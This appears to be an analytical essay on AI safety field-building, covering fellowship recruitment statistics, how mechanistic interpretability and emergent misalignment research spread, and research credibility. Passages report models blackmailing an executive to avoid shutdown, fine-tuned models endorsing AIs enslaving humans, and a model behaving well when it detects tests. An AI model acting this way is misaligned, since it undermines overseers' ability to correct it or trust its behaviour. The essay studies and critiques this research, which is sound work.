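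| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

By this stage, a recruit's connections and earlier work matter more than what first attracted them. MATS (2026) reviewed five cohorts and found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more closely linked to selection than any other kind. People with these references may also have had more relevant experience, so the references themselves may explain only part of the link.

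MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Alumni most often said the fellowship had helped by improving their research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Together, answers about reputation and contacts far outnumbered those about skills, although one person could give several answers. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% said improved skills had helped them in hiring rounds, and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognise.

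Alumni chose whether to answer, so selection bias probably makes the fellowship look better than it is. The earlier survey also found that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a low standard, and fellows might have published something else if they hadn't been accepted.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They also trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. They gave little weight to professors' references because professors praise nearly everyone. A fellowship lets a mentor watch somebody work for months, which a conference talk or a popular forum post can't do. The post may still help persuade the mentor to take the person on.

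Fellows don't always move straight into a job. Chris Clay collected data on more than 600 fellows and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. The estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 may therefore count some people twice. Clay's data also suggested that most fellows stayed in the field, but he judged this quickly by eye, without a formal definition of AI safety work.

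### Whether outreach helps when places are scarce

Asya argues for recruitment by comparing two ways a researcher could use the same amount of time, doing research or persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the researcher has almost doubled their lifetime contribution.

The comparison assumes that the friend adds to the field without displacing anyone. Suppose the friend takes a MATS place and does 100 units of useful research, while the person they displace would have done 90 there. The gain is 10 units, plus whatever that person achieves elsewhere. With 2,203 people competing for 126 places, the next person on the list is probably almost as good.

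Competition for places has grown quickly. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* At ARENA, applications rose from about 280 for the September 2025 course to 571 for the latest one, but both courses had 27 participants.

Unsuccessful applications also take time. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* reports spending 20 to 25 hours on essays for the autumn 2026 cohort. In the summer round, 678 people applied to particular mentors without getting an offer. If each spent ten hours applying, the total would be nearly four years of full-time work, though some will have learned from planning a project.

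People usually reply that better applicants still make better fellows. MATS (2026) supports this, concluding that the quality of fellows depends more on who applies than on how the fellowship chooses among them. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, even though the selection process changed. But the ratings also didn't rise and fall with the number of applicants, which varied from 878 to 1,454 over the same cohorts. Mentors may compare fellows with one another, which would hide a general improvement.

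A rough calculation shows why a larger pool may help so little. If ability follows a bell curve and the fellowship chooses people by their application scores, then:

Average fellow's advantage = r × i

The advantage is measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people vary) above the average applicant. Here, r is the correlation between application scores and ability, and i is how far the successful applicants' scores exceed the average. Choosing 126 people from 2,203 makes i about 2.0. In three cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Explaining 25% of the variation corresponds to r = 0.5.

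The average fellow is then 1.0 standard deviation above the average applicant, or better than about 84% of applicants. If outreach doubles the number of applicants without changing their average ability, i rises to about 2.3 and the average fellow's advantage rises to 1.14 standard deviations, or better than about 87% of applicants. The true r may be higher, because mentors only rated people who got in, but even at r = 0.7, doubling the number of applicants raises the advantage by only 0.2 standard deviations.

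Outreach that attracts stronger applicants has a larger effect. If it raised the average applicant's ability by 0.3 standard deviations, the average fellow would improve by the same amount, without any more rejections. A technical talk at NeurIPS might attract stronger applicants than a popular video, though nobody has compared the applicants each attracts.

Outreach could also increase the number of places by recruiting supervisors. The people MATS interviewed said the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Because organisations can't spare much time for training, they hire people who need little of it. At MATS's current ratio, ten more mentors would allow about 12 more fellows per cohort, if there were funding for them. Since more applicants wouldn't create places, the sycophancy team could achieve more by persuading one professor to supervise safety projects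 than by inspiring dozens of undergraduates.

Undergraduates who first hear about AI safety this year may finish training after many of today's entry-level jobs have gone. Most of the organisations interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments, as AI takes over more of that work. They expected judgement about which problems to study to become more valuable.

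### Who is missing

Women are a minority of MATS applicants, but their share is rising. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 126 of the 517 applicants who stated their gender for the seventh cohort were women (24%), compared with 430 of 1,373 for the tenth (31%). Mentors passed 11.1% of the women and 8.2% of the men in the seventh cohort, and 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men in the tenth. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the imbalance therefore arises before people apply, when outreach could affect it.

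Recruiting mainly through forums and podcasts probably attracts more male applicants. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, men were about twice as likely as women to have first heard of the movement on LessWrong (7.7% against 3.6%) or a podcast (8.3% against 4.4%). About 25% of women had first heard of it from a personal contact, compared with 15% of men. At ARENA, women made up 10 of the 29 participants in January 2026 and 7 of 26 in the following course.

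ARENA lists its participants' countries but not the number of people from each. Each of its last four courses drew people from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Kenya is the only African country on the four lists, Argentina is the only Latin American one, and China appears once. A course in London will suit people who live nearby, but the lists aren't enough to separate the effect of location from differences in who hears about the course, applies and gets in.

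If the field's main shortage is mentors, experienced researchers are the most important group to attract. The latest ARENA course was its most academically senior, with 12 of 26 participants holding or studying for a PhD, but most of them were still students or changing fields, so few could supervise safety research soon. At MATS, the recorded share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28% in the ninth cohort to 8% in the tenth. However, the education figures for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%, so missing data may explain much of the fall.

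Senior people may also be harder to persuade. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examined AI Impacts' 2022 survey and found that machine-learning researchers with five years' experience or less took the risks more seriously than those with more experience. It also found that people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships from AI Safety Support, while academics wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas. The sycophancy team could easily provide project ideas by publishing three unanswered questions from its own work, each small enough for one PhD student, along with the code and data needed to start. A professor could then supervise a safety project without leaving their field.

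## Checking whether outreach changes what gets studied

Suppose the sycophancy team publishes its three unanswered questions, and two years later other researchers have written 20 papers on them. The team would like to know whether its talks, posts and videos contributed to this work. The researchers might have chosen the topic because companies were hiring for it, a funder offered grants, or newer chatbots made the fault easier to study.

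### What would count as evidence

The easiest check is to compare the dates of papers on the topic with the date of the team's first talk. If the number of papers was already growing before the talk, the talk didn't start the trend. If the growth began afterwards, the talk may have helped, but so may other events that year.

Citations show that later researchers knew about the team's result, but not that it changed their plans, since a paper can cite the result in one line of its introduction without having been influenced by it. A paper that reuses the team's data or tests its conjecture is better evidence of influence. Citations also rarely reveal how researchers heard about the result, because someone who learned of it on a podcast will still cite the paper.

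The team could ask the authors where they first came across the idea and what they would have studied otherwise. It should ask early, because people forget. Even then, some may prefer to credit a paper when they got the idea from a short clip.

The best evidence would come from comparing the publicised topic with one that was equally promising but got less publicity. Say two chatbot faults each had 10 papers in the year before the team's campaign. In the year after, the publicised fault has 40 papers and the other has 25. General growth then explains 15 of the 30 extra papers on the publicised fault, and publicity might explain the other 15. This comparison only works if the two topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate, but researchers usually publicise the topics they think will grow fastest.

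Mechanistic interpretability and emergent misalignment have both spread widely in AI safety. Dates, citations and researchers' own accounts are available for both, but neither has a well-matched topic for comparison.

### How mechanistic interpretability spread

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what makes each artificial neuron in a network respond and how connected groups of neurons, called circuits, produce an answer. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues brought the approach to a wide audience in 2020 with *Zoom In*, an illustrated article in the web journal *Distill*.

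Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where the interpretability team publishes much of its work as web articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The series began in December 2021 with a mathematical account of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Three more batches had appeared by September 2022.

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made interpretability much easier to enter. In 2022 he released free software for examining language models' internals and posted a list of 200 open problems on the Alignment Forum, many of them suitable for beginners. ARENA and MATS trained newcomers in the methods. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out a more formal list, written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT. *Transactions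 on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

Conference workshops came later, and ICML hosted the first one dedicated to mechanistic interpretability in 2024. The second, at NeurIPS in December 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted papers of up to four pages as well as longer ones, so a newcomer could submit one small experiment. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes "enormous hype" and says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

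The articles and tutorials came before the large workshops, which is consistent with outreach drawing people in. But language-processing researchers had been holding their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. BlackboxNLP (2025), the eighth, received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 short abstracts. If its submissions grew as fast as those at the newer workshops, something broader than the safety community's articles and tutorials was probably attracting people. Comparing yearly submissions to both sets of workshops would help check this. Submissions would be a better measure than attendance, because many people attend a workshop without ever working on its subject.

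### Money, jobs and better models

Funding probably explains some of the growth. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes tens of millions of dollars arriving after an apparent breakthrough in 2023. Companies also had commercial reasons to pay for the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that customers avoid AI in some high-stakes settings because nobody can explain its decisions, and that the law requires such explanations for mortgages.

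Employers may have strengthened the trend. In MATS's interviews in late 2025, organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established research programme. Newcomers who wanted a job therefore had good reason to choose a topic that already had teams, software and a list of problems. Outreach may have helped establish the topic, but people could then have joined for the jobs alone.

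Cammarata provides the clearest evidence that a particular article changed what people studied. *Zoom In* included a circuit in which a network seemed to spread its representation of a car across several dog neurons. *Zoom In* took this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, studying single neurons would be hopeless, and researchers would first have to untangle the concepts. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this and similar evidence convinced much of the field, including him. He now thinks he and Olah misread the circuit. That circuit is the only example he ever saw, and he knows of no other in print.

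He was there and is admitting a mistake, which makes his account more credible than a success story. But the field had other reasons to believe in superposition. In September 2022 Anthropic's researchers built tiny networks in which they could observe it, so *Zoom In* was not solely responsible for that belief.

### Two leading teams change course

Many researchers took up sparse autoencoders because they believed in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each item would have one clear meaning. Google DeepMind's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why they had moved on from them.

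Nanda and colleagues had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a sparse autoencoder had to be to be useful. The team learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, and this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team concluded that the technique had uses, but not enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

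They recommend starting with a safety problem and using the simplest method that works. In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity linked to this awareness. When the team subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This took some knowledge of the model's internals, but nothing close to a full explanation of how it works, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler technique.

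Nanda presented the argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post appeared. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities substantially "over the past year", from fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

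Some of the influence clearly ran from Anthropic to DeepMind, although the dates alone suggest that DeepMind's post persuaded Anthropic. The post used Lindsey's work as its main example, and Lindsey had commented on a draft. Lindsey's stated reasons also have little to do with anyone's post. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss misconduct. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

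The public debate most clearly affected the third workshop, whose programme Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed around the disagreement between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. This shows that the debate changed what people discussed at a conference, but not yet that it changed what they studied afterwards.

### Whether easy entry drew too many people

One critic of the field, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable. The critic blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for letting one approach dominate for years. Nanda and colleagues are less harsh but accept part of the criticism. They think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are strongly biased towards exciting and complicated techniques, and that curiosity-driven work attracts more people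 than its value justifies.

Good teaching material could skew what gets studied. Suppose one topic has free software, a course and 200 ready-made problems, while an equally important topic has only a few difficult papers. A student with three months to produce something will sensibly choose the first. If thousands of students do the same, the field's priorities will partly depend on which topics have the best teaching material.

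The evidence that the field overinvested in sparse autoencoders is much stronger than the evidence that it trained too many interpretability researchers. Nanda and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the ambitious version of the field was overcrowded. They also think interpretability skills transfer well to other safety problems. Lindsey's team used such skills to investigate Anthropic's incidents, which nobody writing a tutorial in 2022 could have planned for. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on monitors that take little compute and read a model's internal activity.

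Students could also find the objections. The reading list of MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, includes *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, alongside Anthropic's articles. One commenter observed that most people change direction quietly, but Nanda, who had done so much to recruit people, told them publicly that he had changed his mind.

Others think the field is now retreating too far. Another commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and that researchers who only consider plans they expect to work within 10 years are less likely to make such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods based on a model's internals now have to beat simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the techniques that survive will be those that improve a score,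 whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

The ambitious goal may also be more achievable than it looked in 2025. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, sometimes with minor related ones. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a stake in positive results. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz notes that the two percentages don't measure the same thing. He also quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside interpretability celebrating while specialists called the work fine.

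Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came from a fellowship at Anthropic. They found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, the problem was how people studied neural networks' internals, rather than how many did. On this account, a striking example in a popular article sent many of them towards a complicated method, and almost nobody went back to check the example.

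The sycophancy team can reduce this risk when it publishes its three starter problems. In one of them, it could ask students to challenge the original result, for instance by testing whether the 17% failure rate on hard questions appears in models from other companies. The team could also name the simplest rival method and ask students to run it first.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

Emergent misalignment is easier to trace because it began with one paper and has a distinctive name. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that companies had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them a little further on about 6,000 programming exchanges. In each exchange, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

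The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming. The retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to a selected set of these questions about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended harmful actions or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same set. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download.

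Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so further training on code wasn't enough to produce the effect. Models trained on insecure code also stayed well behaved when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The code had the same flaws, so the difference must lie in what the exchange implied about the assistant. One interpretation is that a model trained to deceive users about code learns to act like a malicious character in general.

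The result matters to companies because many let customers train models further on their own data. A customer trying to change one narrow behaviour could make the whole model worse without noticing.

### From a preprint to *Nature*

Betley and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2025, and it spread quickly on social media. By June, a group that included Nanda had found that models made misaligned by different training data represent the misalignment similarly. OpenAI published its own study of the mechanism the same month. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* followed in July, when the original paper also appeared at ICML. In October, students at Algoverse, a research mentoring programme, posted a study of whether examples in a model's prompt could produce the effect without further training. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026.

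Emergent misalignment has since become a standard test case. Shone and Dunlap used models that show it to check whether neurons could help an auditor find hidden behaviour, and MAIA's reading list includes the original paper.

The paper clearly changed what some people studied. The follow-ups use its name in their titles and test its claims, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes itself as building directly on the paper. That is much better evidence of influence than a rise in the number of papers on a broad subject such as interpretability. The journal version can't have caused the first wave of work, because it came out almost a year after the preprint.

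The effect of the publicity is harder to determine. The researchers had surveyed experts before publication, and those experts had not expected the result. Surprising results attract attention on their own. The experiment was also cheap to repeat, and later teams reproduced it in models small enough for a student to run. Without the posts on X, many of the same researchers would probably have found the preprint within months. If so, the publicity mainly made the follow-ups appear sooner.

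Company priorities, funding and better models also affect what gets studied. OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate a fault in its own product. Algoverse could run its safety programme free of charge because philanthropic organisations paid for it, as its founder Kevin Zhu confirmed to Shapira in *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*. Its students therefore needed that funding as well as the research idea. The effect was strongest in two of the most capable models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a team with only the models of 2021 might have seen nothing worth reporting.

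Publicity can also drive researchers away from a topic. Nanda and colleagues advise people to look for neglected problems, and they give emergent misalignment as an example of a problem that isn't neglected, because many people will think of following up a result that has gone viral. So a popular thread might attract ten students to a topic and persuade two experienced researchers to study something else. A count of follow-up papers would include the students' work but not the work the two researchers would have done on the topic.

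Interviews could answer some of these questions. An interviewer could ask the first author on each of the 50 earliest follow-ups when and where they first saw the result, whether they had already planned similar work, and what they dropped to do the follow-up. The interviewer could put the same questions to people who followed up other ICML 2025 safety papers with similar review scores but little social media attention. If both groups mostly found the work through colleagues and paper alerts, social media probably mattered less than it seemed to.

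### Stephen Casper's case against promoting some research

All of this assumes that drawing people into alignment research is good, which Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, disputes for one part of the field. He co-wrote the 2025 list of open problems in interpretability and still spends about half his time on technical safeguards. But when Shapira asked whether he would campaign against alignment research, he said yes. He wants to halt work on making superintelligent systems "intelligently aligned with their creators' goals".

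Casper puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, which he considers high enough to dominate any decision about AI. But he worries less about a system escaping human control than about a handful of companies using extremely powerful AI while everyone else loses influence. A superintelligent system that reliably did what its owner wanted would make that outcome more likely. Since about 2022, he has also come to think that society's ability to govern AI limits safety more than the available technical tools do.

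Casper does not oppose all technical safety research. His own work tests models by manipulating their internal activity or retraining them on harmful data, and tries to build safeguards that withstand both. Such safeguards would be most useful for models that anyone can download and alter, because no company stays in control of them.

Shapira's main objection is tactical. He already tells his audience that AI will be very powerful, that governments should pause it, and that companies' alignment teams aren't doing enough. If he also said that those teams were doing harm and should do less, listeners would hear two messages that sound contradictory. That is a good reason for a campaigner to leave out Casper's argument, but it doesn't show that Casper is wrong.

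They also disagree about the danger. Shapira thinks that superintelligence could soon escape human control, and if he is right, halting alignment research would leave people with even less protection. Casper doubts that intelligence can rise so far above the human level, so he expects companies to remain in control of what they build. His proposal would be riskiest if researchers stopped while companies kept building the systems that the research is meant to align. Both support a pause, which would reduce that risk because nobody would be building those systems.

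Casper's view changes which outreach results count as a success. If a talk persuades ten engineers to work on making a company's future superintelligence obedient, Casper would consider that a setback, though most people in the field would consider it progress. The sycophancy result is less divisive, because users benefit when a chatbot stops agreeing with their mistakes. But Casper and Shapira discuss sycophancy as a product of poor governance, so he might want the team to take its figures to a regulator before trying to recruit anyone.

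## Earning credibility and losing it

Casper objects to some alignment research because it might succeed, while other critics doubt the research or the researchers. Their complaints raise three separate questions: whether the evidence supports a claim, whether outsiders can tell that it does, and whether they trust the person making the claim.

Whether a result is correct, whether others can check it and whether people believe it are separate questions. Suppose the sycophancy team's 17% failure rate on hard questions is correct. If the team keeps its test data private, a professor elsewhere can't confirm the figure. If the team publishes everything but works for the company that sells the chatbot, the professor can confirm the figure and still suspect that the team left out a worse one. People may believe even a weak result if it comes from a famous researcher.

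### The charge of insularity

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is an ethnography of how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. An epistemic culture is the set of habits a group uses to decide what it knows. The paper first traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, then examines four activities: online community-building through careers advice and forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

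Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might encounter the same assumption four times but see the evidence for it only once. The student follows careers advice to a forum, reads a forecast there, enters a competition that takes the forecast for granted, and turns the entry into a paper, which the careers adviser then recommends to the next student.

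They also argue that this close-knit community has outsized influence because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Paul Christiano's career fits that description. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), he co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback, was a top AI official in the US government, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

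Ahmed and colleagues' study gives outsiders a reason to ask whether community members who agree reached their views separately, but it doesn't show that the community's claims are false. Scientists in most fields train one another, share assumptions and advise governments. By design, the study describes one community in depth and leaves out parallel ones, so it can't show whether AI safety is more insular than, say, climate modelling.

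One reply is that the central worry is older than the community. *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Some members have also publicly changed their minds, which would seldom happen in a community that only repeated its own beliefs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

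Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety escaped some of academia's faults by building its own institutions, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, see substantial truth in many of the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Some academics think alignment researchers ignore earlier literature, reinvent known ideas and avoid their best critics. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too impressed by credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public.

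### Stricter rules for evidence

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a remedy in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper that starts from two differences between safety research and the rest of machine learning. Safety researchers need evidence that a system won't do something, even when people try to make it, and they need to know about the worst cases. Most other machine learning researchers want to show that a system can do something, and they report average performance.

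It takes many tests to support a claim that something won't happen. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A chatbot that never failed in 4,000 exchanges could still fail about once in 1,300. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it detects a test.

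Navaie registered a study of how well alignment papers meet such needs, and has reported a pilot on ten of them:

| What the pilot looked for | Papers that had it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| A substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
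| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie gives most weight to the finding that none of the ten papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. But a paper can rarely cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time. Other teams reproduced emergent misalignment within months, and the original preprint would still have scored zero on this measure. A better measure would check two years later whether others had tested each paper's claim.

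The sample of ten papers is also tiny. If 15% of alignment papers had independent verification, a random sample of that size would still contain none about a fifth of the time. Navaie did all the coding alone, so the pilot lacks independent verification. The full study will cover at least 30 papers and use a second coder.

Navaie's proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against the code on a three-level scale. A four-level "disclosure ladder" lets researchers hold back dangerous or commercially confidential details without hiding everything else. The code aims only to make safety claims easier for outsiders to inspect and contest, not to certify that a system is safe.

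Coders who applied the scale to eight alignment papers agreed well (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that higher-scoring papers are more often right.

The code would help with the first two questions, because a team that expects an audit has reason to run better tests and keep better records. It would do less to address Ahmed and colleagues' charge. If the sycophancy team asks a former colleague from the same fellowship to repeat its experiment, the repeat may be formally independent while both people share the same assumptions. An ethics researcher or a sceptic from another part of machine learning would be a more convincing checker. The code also governs only how researchers support a claim, not which questions funders pay them to ask.

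Companies are also reluctant to be the first to report their worst failures, because they would look worse than competitors that report averages. Navaie recognises this and looks to institutions to change the incentive. A conference could do so by requiring worst-case results from everyone.

### How the blackmail experiment lost its conditions

A well-documented claim can still mislead when people repeat it outside the paper. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model controlled an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether the model threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did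 in 80%.

The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options besides blackmail and failure. They also acknowledged that putting the important facts close together may have encouraged the models to treat the affair as something they were expected to use. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. In one variation, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

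Anthropic had described an earlier version of the test in May, in the safety report for Claude Opus 4. The BBC's headline was that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed. The article explained that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, but people who read only the headline missed this. *Fortune*'s headline in June included the 96% blackmail rate and the threat to the model, but not the fact that the company was invented. That November, the American television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Anthropic staff. It said that the company was fake and the test extreme, but also reported that researchers had identified some of the model's internal activity as panic.

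Without its conditions, the 96% sounds like an estimate of how often AI models blackmail people. That frequency depends on two numbers:

Chance of blackmail = chance of such a situation × chance of blackmail in that situation

The experiment measured only how often a model attempted blackmail in the test scenario. If one deployment in a million put a model in a similar position, a rate of 96% would mean about one blackmail attempt per million deployments. Nobody knows how often real deployments do so, and the frequency could rise as companies give AI agents more access to private messages.

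If researchers put a result and its condition in the same sentence, people who quote the result are less likely to leave the condition out. "When we left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement, it chose blackmail in 96% of runs" is nearly as easy to quote as the figure alone.

### Lessons from apes

A month after the blackmail paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*. They criticise research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend, and compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers at the time reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying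 his teachers.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research risks the same mistakes. They say it relies too much on anecdotes, attributes human traits to models too readily, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also warn of groupthink, because a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers and many of them already expected AI to be dangerous. Ahmed and colleagues make a similar charge, but Summerfield and colleagues include people inside a government body that studies AI risk, who are harder to dismiss as hostile or uninformed.

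The criticism applies only partly to the blackmail experiment. Anthropic counted outcomes over many runs and included a control. Models that faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals almost never resorted to blackmail, so the threat or the conflict made a difference. But the control doesn't distinguish wanting to survive from completing a familiar kind of story. Researchers could learn more by giving the models an honest way to object to the replacement, or by placing the emails about the affair among 200 unrelated ones. "Panic" is a better example of what Summerfield and colleagues object to, because it describes a pattern of numbers as an emotion.

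Researchers defend such staged demonstrations as "model organisms", a term from biology for easily studied species such as fruit flies. Transformer describes three questions they can help answer: whether researchers can get a model to misbehave at all, whether this takes a lot of effort or so little that misbehaviour will probably be common in real use, and whether a proposed remedy works where everyone can measure success and failure. Staged tests suit the first and third questions well but are weaker on the second, because the researchers who design the scenario also decide how much pressure to apply.

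Waiting for natural cases would avoid this problem, but somebody might get hurt first. The hacking incident with OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 showed that serious misconduct is no longer confined to invented companies. That supports the general warning behind the staged tests, but it doesn't confirm the 96% figure or any particular account of why the models chose blackmail.

### A journal for alignment

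Some alignment researchers have responded to the field's credibility problems by founding the Alignment Journal. They want it to be as fast as a forum, as prestigious as a machine-learning conference and as thorough as a good traditional journal. They are mainly seeking theoretical and conceptual work, which they think existing venues serve worst. Conference reviewers tend to favour measurable short-term gains, traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and expert criticism on forums goes mostly to the most popular posts.

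The founders chose a journal over a conference so that authors could submit at any time. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring fields, while many conference reviewers are people who have submitted papers themselves. Deadlines make reviewers work faster but can also make them careless, so the founders would rather pay reviewers to be quick. They can add a conference later.

#### Reviewer abstracts and semi-confidential review

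Experts may spend days reviewing a conference paper, but most readers learn only that it was accepted. The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with a second abstract, written by one of the paper's reviewers, that covers its strengths, weaknesses, assumptions and likely readers. In a trial, the reviewer Daniel Herrmann warned that a decision theory paper's theorems rely on strong assumptions and that people hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs disappointing. A journalist or grantmaker could learn more from this than from an acceptance. Authors don't have to endorse the second abstract, but they can withdraw their paper if they and the reviewers can't agree on it.

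In the planned review process, reviewers stay anonymous and their discussion with the authors stays private until the journal decides. This lets a PhD student criticise a professor without fear of reprisal. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, which gives them a reason to do careful work. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without outsiders finding out, because the journal names reviewers only when it accepts a paper.

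#### Paying reviewers

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Their suggested starting formula is:

Payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + abstract bonus

Quality is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. Reviewers have four weeks, and the bonus for writing the abstract is $300. For a 20-page paper, the founders give two examples:

| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, with the abstract |
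|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

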